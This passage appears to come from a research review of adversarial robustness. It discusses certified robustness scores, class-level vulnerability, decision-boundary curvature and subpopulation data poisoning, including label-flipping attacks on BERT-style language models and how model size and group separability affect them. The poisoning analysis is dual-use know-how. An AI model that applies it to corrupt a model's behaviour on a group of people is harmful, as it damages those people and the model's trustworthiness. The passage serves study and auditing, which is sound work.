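Both papers call the score certified, meaning it is a proven lower bound on the distance to the boundary. A setting called the temperature, T, complicates this claim. The evaluator divides all the class scores by T before turning them into confidences, so T controls how confident a network appears. Like any rescaling of the scores, this doesn't move the boundary, but it changes g(x).

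Take an image with scores of 2 for the correct class and 1 for the only other class, and use softmax to turn them into confidences:

| Temperature | Lead in confidence | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 1.25 |

If the image is 0.2 from the boundary, only the value in the first row is a valid lower bound. At a low enough temperature, every correctly classified image scores 1.25, however close it is to the boundary. In Nanda and colleagues' logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the median distance was only 0.40. The formula therefore can't be a lower bound for every classifier and temperature, although the theorem behind it is stated without restricting either.

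The gap in the argument seems to be in the proof by Li and colleagues. They consider images made by a generator, a program that turns random noise into pictures. The proof uses the fact that the average of a function over noise drawn from a bell curve changes only slowly as the noise is shifted. This limits the effect of shifting the generator's input, but the limit doesn't carry over to an attacker's changes to the finished picture.

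The score can still be useful without the guarantee. Li and colleagues found that its average was below the average change the Carlini-Wagner attack needed in all 17 CIFAR-10 networks. In one network, they also compared the two for 20 individual images, and the score was lower each time. The scores of adversarially trained networks tend to change gradually as the image changes, so a large lead usually means a long distance to the boundary. This evidence supports using the score as an estimate but doesn't establish the guarantee, and attack results give only upper bounds on the distance.

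Calibration makes the score even less of a guarantee. Li and colleagues chose the temperature that made the ranking of networks match attack results most closely. To avoid running attacks, Shah and colleagues instead matched it to the ranking by clean accuracy, which gave temperatures of 2.70 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this calibration lowered one network's score from 0.47 to 0.33 and raised another's from 0.09 to 0.24. On ImageNet, it raised the top network's score from 0.55 to 0.80. The decision boundaries did not change, and the procedure does not check that the new scores are still below the true distances.

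Calibration improved the rank correlation with robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 0.66 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The calibrated score is best read as a ranking of networks that is partly fitted to accuracy. The finding about cats doesn't depend on calibration, because it comes from the scores at a temperature of 1.

### Does a shared weak class point to the data?

Shah and colleagues take the consistency of their results as a sign that class vulnerability is "an intrinsic data property" and not a product of training. "Cat" came last in 13 of 17 networks, which would almost never happen if every class were equally likely to come last, so the pattern is not an accident of individual training runs. But the networks have much in common besides their data, and those other similarities could also explain the consistency.

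A group can be weak in every network because every network has learned the same avoidable boundary. The 17 networks were all trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all with some form of adversarial training. Four research papers supplied 11 of them, often as larger and smaller versions of the same method, so the 17 are not independent. A training objective that gives up performance on the hardest class to improve the average would do so for the same class each time. Networks of similar design may also learn similar boundaries, much as different random starts led to the same boundary in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' 100-dimensional experiment.

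There is direct evidence that adversarial training makes networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are most sensitive to under attack. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts even when their designs differed, while pairs with at least one ordinarily trained classifier showed almost no similarity. Attacks also transferred much better between adversarially trained classifiers. So some of the agreement among 17 such networks is to be expected from the training method alone. However, the paper compared parts of images, not classes, and Benz and colleagues found similar patterns of accuracy across classes even in ordinarily trained networks.

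Results from other kinds of images are less uniform. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested networks that compare satellite images of the same place and label what has changed. Which classes were most vulnerable depended on the dataset and the model. According to the paper, a low attack success rate means little for a class that is rare or that the network barely recognises even without an attack.

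Models from different companies are a better test because they probably don't share training data. Li and colleagues sent generated faces to six online services that classify gender, with 500 faces for each group. In all six, faces with glasses had a lower GREAT Score than faces without (0.46 versus 0.67 in one service and 0.93 versus 1.13 in another). Young faces also scored lower than old ones in all six, though in some services the difference was small. Li and colleagues also attacked one model, DeepFace, with up to 100 queries per image. Under attack, it classified 66% of faces with glasses correctly and 89% of faces without, so the group with the lower score was also easier to attack.

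This makes it more likely that something about the images is responsible, as glasses cover part of the face. But all the pictures came from one generator, and another classifier supplied the "correct" gender labels. If those labels were less reliable for faces with glasses, every service would appear weaker on that group.

### An experiment that would separate data from model

Comparing more networks on the same images can't show whether a weakness they all share comes from the data or from training methods they have in common. An experiment would have to vary the data and the model separately.

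For the model, one would train very different classifiers on the same images: convolutional networks, transformers and methods that compare images with their nearest neighbours, each with several random starts, and with both ordinary and adversarial training where the method allows it. The average distance of group g in model m then splits into four parts:

$$\bar{d}_{g,m} = \text{overall} + \text{model}_m + \text{group}_g + \text{interaction}_{g,m}$$

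The model term measures how robust a classifier is overall. The group term measures weakness shared by all the classifiers, and the interaction measures weaknesses specific to some of them. A large interaction that varies with the training objective would suggest that the objective is a cause, while one that varies with the design would suggest that the shape of the boundary is.

A large group term would not show whether the data is the cause, so the data has to change as well. Removing every dog from training and testing would test whether cats are weak because they resemble dogs. If they are, cats should move farther from the boundary, relative to the other classes, in all the models. With synthetic images like those of Richardson and Weiss, the best possible classifier is known, so one could also check whether the groups closest to its boundary are the ones closest to the boundaries that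 networks learn.

The distances should be measured only on correctly classified images, so that low accuracy isn't mistaken for a short distance. None of these audits has checked whether an attack overestimates the distance more for some groups than for others, which complete verification on small networks could test.

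## Whether curved and intricate boundaries explain the gap

Nanda and colleagues found gaps between groups even in logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, so a gap can occur without curvature. Curvature could still cause part of the gap in deep networks if the boundary bends more sharply around some groups and those bends bring it closer to them.

### What a bend changes

If the nearest point of the boundary is 0.2 away from an image, the smallest successful change has length 0.2, whether the boundary there is flat, curves around the image or curves away from it.

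Curvature matters when an attacker can't move the image straight towards the nearest point on the boundary. Suppose that point is 0.2 away and the attacker moves the image at 45 degrees to the shortest route. The change has to be 0.28 long if the boundary is flat, 0.24 if it is an arc of radius 0.5 that curls around the image, and 0.42 if the same arc curves away from the image. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) points out that two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can differ in their robustness to chance disturbances because the boundary has a different shape near each. Curvature plays the same role in Fawzi and colleagues' theory of random noise and in the theory of shared attacks in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017).

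A group enclosed by a curved boundary would therefore be more vulnerable to noise and shared attacks than its distance from the boundary suggests. Curvature can affect vulnerability to the smallest possible attack only indirectly, if whatever causes the curvature also moves the boundary closer to the images.

### The boundary in fifty directions

The most detailed measurements of boundary shape come from Paiton and colleagues. They used ordinarily trained and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. The adversarial versions were trained on image changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5. They measured distances for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly.

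For each image, they first looked for the smallest change that fools the network, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, then for the smallest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. The m-th search minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x + \delta_m)} + c\,\|\delta_m\|$$

where L is the training loss and c is a weight that the program tunes during the search. The first term falls as the network becomes more wrong, and the second keeps the change short. Three conditions apply: the network must misclassify the altered image, every pixel value must stay in its valid range, and $\delta_m$ must be perpendicular to all the earlier changes.

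The second condition fixes an error in some earlier studies. Researchers chose perpendicular directions first and then cut off pixel values outside the valid range, which changed the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 images, no pair of directions was still perpendicular.

The table shows how many of the 100 images were still classified correctly after a change of a given size in the nearest or the tenth-nearest direction. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

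| L2 size | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarial, nearest | Adversarial, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

At a size of 0.5, the ordinary network failed on every image in each of the ten nearest directions. The distance grew fastest over the first few directions, then slowly.

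The boundary could still be farther away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the ones they had found and searched for the boundary along each. It was usually about as close, but in a minority of cases it was much farther away. They conclude that the boundary is close to images throughout large, continuous subspaces. This contradicts two older accounts, in which successful attacks land in small isolated pockets or on sharp spikes of the boundary that are close in only one or two directions.

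The evidence has limits. The search is greedy, so it may miss a better set of directions, and the lengths it finds are only upper bounds on the distance. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available. For the ordinary network, the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values in up to 60% of the random directions. The distance statistics leave those directions out, even though no valid image along them would have fooled the network.

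### How sharply the boundary bends

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues take the difference between two class scores, $F = f_i - f_j$, which is zero on the boundary between those classes. For a direction v of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top \nabla^2 F\, v}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

The numerator is how quickly the slope of F changes along v, and the denominator is how steep F is. A curvature of 2 means that the boundary bends like a circle of radius 0.5. Each boundary point has 3,071 principal curvatures, in mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary. They are positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away.

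The formula applies only to networks whose scores change smoothly. The usual ReLU units produce flat pieces joined at creases, so this part of the study used networks with a smooth alternative. It covered 50 images, five from each class, with ten boundary points per image.

Curvature is easy to calculate incorrectly. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, every curvature should be 1, but a formula from earlier work by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by about 150 on average. The new formula was correct to many decimal places. Paiton and colleagues leave open whether the error affected earlier published results. The error wouldn't undo the finding that random changes along a few shared directions fooled a network on nearly 85% of new images, because that figure counts successful attacks.

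The main results were:

- Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. In the ordinary network, the average near images tended to be negative.
- The boundary bent more sharply within the space of nearest directions than within random subspaces.
- The boundary bent more sharply between an image and its altered copy than between two test images.
- Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter, most of all near the images.
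- Training method had far more effect on both distance and curvature than network design did, though the curvature check on the larger network used only ten images.

The negative average curvature is evidence against the idea that ordinary networks wrap their boundary tightly around each image. But an average over thousands of directions can be negative even if the boundary curves inward along a few shared directions, and a shared attack needs only those few. The images also came from the test set, so the result provides little evidence about the boundary around memorised training examples.

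### Why flat and robust go together

Paiton and colleagues also report that vulnerability rises with curvature. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) found the same pattern across a wider range of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The boundaries of ordinary networks were far more curved than those of attack-resistant ones, and among the resistant networks, those with flatter boundaries tended to be more accurate under attack.

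Part of this link is purely geometric. Magnifying the input space by a factor of four around an image makes the distance to the boundary four times as long and reduces every curvature to a quarter, although the boundary's shape doesn't change. Distance also limits curvature directly. At the nearest point, the boundary can't curve around the image with a radius smaller than the distance, or it would come closer somewhere else. The inward curvature at that point can therefore be as high as 5 for an image 0.2 from the boundary, but only 1.25 for an image 0.8 away.

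Magnification probably can't explain all of the flattening. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the average L2 change needed to fool a CIFAR-10 network was 0.21 after ordinary training and 0.73 after adversarial training with L∞ attacks, about 3.5 times as much. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training lowered a normalised measure of curvature by a factor of more than 1,000. That drop is much larger than the increase in distance, although the networks differ and the measure isn't the curvature of the boundary itself.

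These comparisons are all between different networks and averaged over every class, so they don't show whether the boundary within one network bends more around the weak groups than around the strong ones.

### Flatter boundaries, wider gaps

Adversarial training flattens the boundary and pushes it away from the data, yet at the usual budget of 8/255 the gap between classes grows. This suggests that bends are not the main cause of the gap, since flattening the boundary should then narrow it. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, robust error fell from 100% on every class to between about 34% on cars and 83% on cats. They describe the differences before adversarial training as "negligible". Training against stronger attacks seems to widen the gap further. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a larger budget during training leads to more variation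 between classes.

An attack that fools the network on every image can't reveal a gap between subgroups. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples*, the average L∞ change needed to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was about 0.006. An attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is five times as large, so the network would still fail on nearly every image of a class that was twice as far from the boundary as another. After adversarial training the average was 0.024, so the same budget falls in the middle of the range of distances and can reveal differences between classes.

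For example, suppose an ordinary network correctly classifies five images of cats and five of cars. The cat images lie 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.2 from the decision boundary, in units of 1/255, and the car images lie 0.8, 1.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.4 from it, so the car images are twice as far away on average. Suppose also that adversarial training multiplies all ten distances by four. The table gives the share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify.

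| Budget (invented data) | Ordinary: cats | Ordinary: cars | Adversarial: cats | Adversarial: cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cars were twice as far from the decision boundary as cats both before and after adversarial training, so training did not change their relative safety. The same 40-point gap existed before training at a budget of 2/255, but someone who tested only at 8/255 would not see it until after training.

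Two studies found gaps of this kind in networks trained without adversarial training. Benz and colleagues measured the robustness of each class in an 18-layer network and found clear differences, which were larger after adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues found differences in boundary distance in all five of their deep networks.

However, the reply can't explain changes in clean error, which involves no attack budget. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gap in clean error between cats and cars also widened in percentage points, though not as a ratio.

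So the puzzle is weaker evidence against curvature than it first seems. The wider gap at 8/255 may be mostly an effect of the budget, in which case it doesn't show that flattening the boundary made anything worse. But this explanation doesn't support curvature as the cause either. If the boundary became far flatter and the ratio between the classes' distances to it stayed the same, curvature wasn't what put cats closer. Whether the ratio did stay the same can't be determined from the published error rates at a single budget.

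### A case where shape does decide which class loses

Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a model's majority answer under random noise, hurts some classes because of the shape of their regions. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that it shrinks enclosed regions, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes how large, unenclosed regions expand into the space that the enclosed ones lose.

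A ball shows why curvature matters here. Suppose one of two classes occupies a ball of radius R in D dimensions. Noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value is almost always perpendicular to any given direction, so it moves nearly every point outward from the centre. A point at distance r ends up at about $\sqrt{r^2 + \sigma^2 D}$. The majority of noisy copies stay inside only if that is less than R, so the ball's radius shrinks to about

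$$\sqrt{R^2 - \sigma^2 D}$$

In CIFAR-10's input space, smoothing a classifier with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.12 shrinks a ball-shaped decision region of radius 10 to a radius of about 7.5 and eliminates one of radius 6, but it doesn't move a flat boundary.

With much more noise, at σ = 3, Mohapatra and colleagues' networks averaged about 1% accuracy on the worst class and 41% on the best. The networks also trained on noisy images, so smoothing alone may not explain the whole difference. Smoothing does tend to shrink enclosed regions, but this mainly lowers accuracy, and it doesn't happen in unsmoothed networks.

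### Curvature measured group by group

No study appears to have measured the curvature of a deep image network's boundary separately for each group and compared it with the groups' distances. Paiton and colleagues had balanced classes but pooled them when measuring both curvature and distance. The only result they break down by class is the mix of wrong answers surrounding an image. They summarise it with entropy, which is zero if every nearby region belongs to one class and rises as the mix becomes more even. In the ordinary ResNet-50, entropy was 1.56 for cats, 1.01 for cars and 1.79 for trucks, so cats, usually the weakest class, didn't stand out. Adversarial training raised the figure for cats to 1.97 in the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 1.53 to 1.41 in the larger network.

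Three other studies compare groups by curvature, but none of them uses the curvature of the decision boundary. *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (Ma, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) measured the curvature of the cloud of points that each class forms in a network's internal features. Classes with more sharply curved clouds had lower accuracy, even when all classes had the same number of examples, and this link grew stronger during training. However, this was accuracy on unattacked inputs, and a class with a curved cloud can still have a flat boundary. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that the curvature of the loss was often much larger for minority groups. The paper defines this curvature as how the loss bends when the network's parameters change, but an evasion attack changes only the input.

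The closest match is a paper from a different field, *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026). It studies how to tell a person rejected by a classifier what they would need to change to be accepted. The simplest method moves in the score's steepest direction by the distance calculated from a linear approximation, which is the same as the first step of DeepFool. If the score curves downward along the way, the step stops short of the boundary.

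Yueksel tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, using small networks with 11 input features. The step reached the boundary for 67% of rejected African-American defendants and 89% of rejected Caucasian defendants. Almost the same shares, 66% and 87%, had scores that didn't bend downward at the starting point. Curvature can therefore differ between groups of people, and this difference can affect whether the step reaches the boundary.

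This doesn't show that curvature caused the difference. The linear approximation was also less accurate for African-American defendants because their steps were longer relative to the slope of the score. Once Yueksel had accounted for that, curvature explained only 29% to 36% of the gap. Two other datasets showed no gap of 10 points or more. The curvature measured was also that of the score on the way to the boundary, and rescaling the score can change this curvature without moving the boundary. On COMPAS, the step's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the rescaling.

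The one-step estimate of the distance to the decision boundary was too short for a third of one group and a ninth of the other. A robustness audit that relied on this estimate would have made the first group look easier to attack than it was.

### The measurement that would decide

A first step is to measure distance and curvature for the same images, class by class, on a much larger sample. If distances within a class typically vary by 60% of their average, a study with ten images per class could reliably detect only differences of about 75% or more between two classes' average distances. Using all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images per class would lower that threshold to about 8%.

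*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates that a slice through the same boundary can look sharply curved or almost flat depending on its direction. The rule for choosing directions therefore has to be the same for every group. Multiplying each curvature by the image's distance to the boundary would also help. Magnifying the space doesn't change this product, so a group wouldn't score higher merely because its images are closer to the boundary.

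Even a perfect correlation between boundary curvature and the gap wouldn't show that curvature causes the gap, so researchers also need to flatten the boundary and measure whether the gap changes. Adversarial training is poorly suited to this test because it also changes the training objective. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes an alternative, a penalty on how steeply the network responds to its input, which made a network about as flat as adversarial training did. One could train the same architecture on the same images with ordinary training, with that penalty and with adversarial training, and repeat each from several random starts.

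The ratio between the groups' median distances to the boundary is the quantity to compare, since it doesn't depend on an attack budget. If the penalty flattens the boundary and the median distance for cats moves closer to that for cars, curvature was part of the cause of the gap. If both distances grow by the same factor, curvature explains the network's overall weakness but not which class is weakest. If the ratio changes only under adversarial training, the training objective is the likelier cause. The penalty is averaged over all images, so it could also favour some classes. Measuring how much it flattens the boundary around each class would show whether it did.

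## Whether larger networks make a subgroup easier to corrupt through training data

A poisoning attack moves the decision boundary, so a group's risk depends on how easily the boundary shifts near its members. A network with more capacity can bend its boundary around a small region without changing the rest, which should make a single group easier to corrupt. Experiments on small and medium-sized networks mostly support this, but the effect depends heavily on the group's size and what surrounds it.

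### Damage that an average hides

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, defined an attack that aims to ruin a model's accuracy on one group and leave everyone else's alone. A rule F marks each input as inside the group, F(x) = 1, or outside it, F(x) = 0. If $\hat{y}$ is the answer of a model trained on clean data and $\hat{y}_p$ that of a model trained on poisoned data, then

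$$\text{target damage} = \Pr[\hat{y}_p(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1] - \Pr[\hat{y}(x) \neq y \mid F(x) = 1]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs with F(x) = 0. A successful attack has high target damage and low collateral damage. Both are measured on new test data, so the attack must also harm group members the attacker never saw. It works without altering any inputs once the model is in use, whereas a backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave only when an input contains a hidden trigger.

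Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) points out that misclassifying a group can't lower overall accuracy by more than the group's share of the data. If the group makes up 3% of the data, a model that gets every member wrong loses at most 3 percentage points.

Jagielski and colleagues already saw signs that a network's capacity affects how easily a subgroup can be corrupted. The table gives the average target damage over the five worst-hit groups, with one poisoned example for every real member of the group. A clustering program formed the groups. IMDB is a set of film reviews, which the model sorts into positive and negative.

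| Dataset | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 61.6% |
| UTKFace (predicting gender) | 13.2% | 38.5% |
| IMDB | 2.9% | 12.9% |

On UTKFace and IMDB, the "larger" and "smaller" models had the same design and number of parameters, so the comparison is about how much of the network the poisoned data could change. Training could adjust only the last part of the smaller model (about 8,000 parameters on UTKFace), but all of the larger one (134 million). On CIFAR-10, the two models had different designs, and only the larger one had been trained on other photographs beforehand.

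### A majority vote inside each group

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama et al., 2024) offers a theory of why capacity should matter. In the paper, a learner is δ-local if its chance of giving a particular answer on any training example differs by at most δ from its chance of giving that answer on a random member of the same group. When δ is zero, the learner in effect bases each group's answer on that group's own examples. If it also minimises the number of training errors, it must give each group its majority label.

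Suppose a group has 300 members in the training data, all correctly given the same label, and an attacker flips 200 of the labels. If the learner keeps predicting the original label for the group, it makes 200 training errors. If it predicts the flipped label, it makes only 100, so it switches and misclassifies every future member of the group. If the attacker had flipped only 140 labels, the learner would have kept the original label, because that would produce 140 errors rather than 160.

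Gupta and colleagues prove that such an attack exists for any group, however small, with probability at least $1 - e^{-9\gamma n/5}$, where γ is the group's share of the data and n is the number of training examples. (Their theorem allows the attacker 2γn flips, about twice the group's expected size, but the argument needs flips for only a little over half of the group's members.) The proof covers only δ = 0. Applying it to larger networks requires inferring that a small δ has much the same effect and that larger networks have a smaller δ. The second inference rests on evidence that large networks memorise more of their rare examples.

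A linear model behaves quite differently, because its boundary can't go around the group. Suppose it can reach the 300 members only by also sweeping over 250 correctly labelled members of neighbouring groups. Staying put costs 200 errors, while moving costs 100 in the group and 250 outside it. The boundary stays, and the attack fails. More generally, if the attacker flips f of a group's m labels and the boundary would have to sweep over r neighbours, moving pays only when

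$$2f - m > r$$

A fully local learner has r = 0. A flexible network presumably has a small r, and a rigid model presumably has a large one. The next table applies this rule to three invented groups, with two thirds of the labels flipped in each.

| Group size | Errors saved inside the group by moving | Flexible model, r = 40 | Rigid model, r = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | stays | stays |
| 300 | 100 | moves | stays |
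| 3,000 | 1,000 | moves | moves |

By this crude count, capacity determines the outcome only for the middle group. Real training doesn't simply count errors, and r would differ from group to group, so the rule is only a rough guide.

Gupta and colleagues drew the same contrast using clusters of points in a plane. Poisoning one cluster hardly moved the boundary of logistic regression, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place. The boundary of a two-layer network with 300 units, however, bent to include the poisoned cluster.

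### 1,626 poisoning experiments

They then tested the idea on three real datasets, with groups defined by human-readable labels. Adult contains census records, divided into 63 groups by ethnicity, gender and education. CivilComments has about 269,000 internet comments for training, grouped by whether they are toxic and whom they mention, for example "nontoxic, buddhist". CelebA has about 163,000 photographs of celebrities, grouped by features such as age and hair colour. The attack strength α is the number of flipped labels for each clean label left in the group, so the example with 200 of 300 labels flipped has α = 2.

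| Dataset | Task | Models | Extra damage in the largest model, α = 1 | Extra damage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000? | Logistic regression and small networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Four language models, BERT Tiny to DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | Gender | ResNet-18, -50 and -101 | 0% | 22% |

These percentages are relative to the damage in the smallest model. If the smallest model lost 20 points of accuracy on a group, "45% more" means the largest lost 29.

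A larger model often starts out more accurate, so it has more accuracy to lose. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy after poisoning. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups of comments, and the larger face model was less accurate on 6 of 8 groups. This also suggests that larger models are easier to corrupt, but it is weaker evidence than the averages. If size made no difference and the groups were independent, splits at least this uneven would occur about 11% and 29% of the time, respectively.

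The results by group size look a good deal like the toy table:

- The smallest groups hardly suffered. Average damage was 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even under strong attacks.
- Large groups suffered in every model. At α = 2, damage differed between models by only 2 points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA.
- Mid-sized groups depended most on capacity. For the 314 comments labelled "nontoxic, buddhist", damage was 2% in BERT Tiny and 82% in BERT Medium.

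Attacks on large groups unsurprisingly succeed in every model, because they alter many labels. Flipping two thirds of the labels in CelebA's largest group changes about 40,000 of them, a quarter of the whole training set. Flipping the same share in the group of 314 comments changes about 210 labels, less than 0.1% of its dataset.

Size is not the only factor, though. For the group "toxic, black", which has 3,111 comments, damage differed by at most 22 points between models. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that CelebA had too few mid-sized groups to establish the pattern for photographs.

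The paper's conclusion that complexity raises the risk "particularly in cases involving underrepresented subpopulations" holds for the 314 comments, which are about 0.1% of the dataset. But the very rarest groups were the hardest to corrupt in the same experiments, so the conclusion doesn't extend to them.

One reason may be that a large network can memorise a flipped label without applying it to other examples, like the classifiers in Paleka and Sanyal's toy problem, which are wrong only in a tiny region around each mislabelled point. The group is harmed only if the error spreads to its other members, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that it didn't in the smallest groups. More capacity could then even protect a group, if it let the network isolate the bad labels.

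Another reason is that the attacker could only flip existing labels, so a small group allowed few poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker add examples instead. On Adult groups with 10 to 100 members, damage averaged 19.5 points in the five worst-hit groups at α = 2. These were the worst of many groups, so they don't contradict a low average, but they show that a small group isn't automatically safe.

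### Wide variation even in linear models

Some subgroups are easier to corrupt than others even in linear models, so capacity alone can't explain the differences. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify half the group, then divided that number by the size of the clean training set. They tested 12,317 groups in synthetic data and 2,736 in the Adult dataset.

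The amount of poisoned data needed to corrupt a subgroup varied widely. In one synthetic dataset with well-separated classes, it ranged from just over 5% of the training set's size to nearly 36%. In the Adult dataset, two similarly sized groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in their recorded relationship status, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Corrupting the group listed as "Not in family" took poisoned data equal to 7% of the training set, or roughly 1,100 examples, while corrupting the group listed as "Unmarried" took 2%, or roughly 300.

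A group was harder to corrupt when a model had to do much worse on the clean data to misclassify it. The group's size, its clean accuracy and the clean model's loss on it did not predict the difficulty. The required drop in performance is close to r in the inequality above. Its link to difficulty comes partly from the attack method, which steered the model towards one that misclassifies the group but does little worse on the clean data overall. But it also explains differences between groups that otherwise look alike. Two synthetic groups had perfect accuracy, similar sizes and roughly the same distance to the boundary, yet one took half as many poisoned examples to corrupt as the other.

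Jagielski and colleagues suggested that groups close to the boundary might be easier to poison. Rose and colleagues found this pattern when comparing datasets, since groups in poorly separated datasets were generally easy to corrupt. Within a dataset, however, a group's clean accuracy and loss, which both reflect its average distance to the boundary, were not strongly linked to how hard it was to poison. A group that is easy to attack by changing its inputs is therefore not necessarily easy to attack through the training data, at least in linear models.

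Rose and colleagues found no link between a group's size and the amount of poison needed to do a fixed amount of damage. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups suffered more, but they fixed the attack as a proportion of the group, so a group ten times as large received ten times as many flipped labels. If mainly the surrounding data holds the boundary in place, the amount of poison needed has little to do with the group's size, and a proportional attack reaches that amount only in the larger groups. This would explain both results.

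Rose and colleagues also tried to describe the vulnerable groups in plain terms. Their attacks targeted people earning up to $50,000. Among some groups of similar size, those in which more high earners shared the targets' characteristics were easier to corrupt. But groups with similar shares of high earners still varied widely in how easy they were to corrupt, so an auditor could not have identified the vulnerable ones from their descriptions.

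### Whether the model can tell who is in the group

Damage also varied across the three datasets in *Fragile Giants* in a way that capacity doesn't explain. For a group making up 3% of the training data, damage in the largest model reached about 80% on Adult, 35% on CivilComments and 25% on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how easy it is to identify group members from the data. Adult lists ethnicity and gender as input columns, and CivilComments contains words that indicate the group, but a model trained on CelebA has to infer age or hair colour from pixels.

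Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this property subgroup separability. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express it with the law of total probability, where x is an image, y the diagnosis and a the patient's group:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

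The last factor is separability, or how well the image identifies a patient's group. If the image identifies the group, one term dominates, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. With no information about group in the image, the model applies the same blend of the groups' rules to every patient.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and an ambiguous scan has a 60% chance of showing disease in either group. If someone mislabels a quarter of the ill patients in group 1 as healthy, only 45% of that group's ambiguous scans will be labelled ill in the training data. A model that can recognise group 1 will then call a group 1 patient with an ambiguous scan healthy, while a model that can't will learn the average across both groups, 52.5%, and still call the patient ill. The other group's correct labels protect group 1 in the second model, much as neighbouring groups hold a rigid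 boundary in place.

Jones and colleagues ran this test on eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient characteristic. To measure separability, they trained networks to predict the group and calculated the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect recognition. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for predicting sex from retinal photographs to 0.99 for predicting sex from chest X-rays.

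Mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases caused no significant loss of accuracy in the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, while the other group mostly didn't.

All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are images of skin or the retina, so the difference could come partly from the type of image or the size of the datasets. The trend among the X-rays is better evidence that separability matters.

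A model can treat groups differently only if it can tell them apart, at least implicitly. If the images carried no information about group membership, no model could distinguish the groups, whatever its capacity. The model doesn't need group membership as an input, though. Jagielski and colleagues reduced accuracy on groups defined by race and age in UTKFace, even though the network received only pixels.

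The model also does not have to recognise the groups before the poisoning starts, because training on biased labels can apparently teach it to distinguish them. Jones and colleagues retrained the last layer of their diagnostic networks to predict the group. Networks trained on biased labels had encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, while networks trained on clean labels showed no significant link between the two.

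Groups that a network already separates are even easier to corrupt. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues formed groups by clustering either the raw images or the network's internal features. Average damage in the five worst-hit groups rose from 18.7% with raw images to 32.7% with features from the last layer. Larger networks may make subgroups easier to corrupt partly because they can form more features that separate groups, but none of these studies varied separability and capacity independently.

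### Language models with billions of parameters

The largest models in these group experiments had little more than 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Tests on larger models mostly concern targets other than subgroups, and their results conflict on whether size makes a model easier to corrupt.

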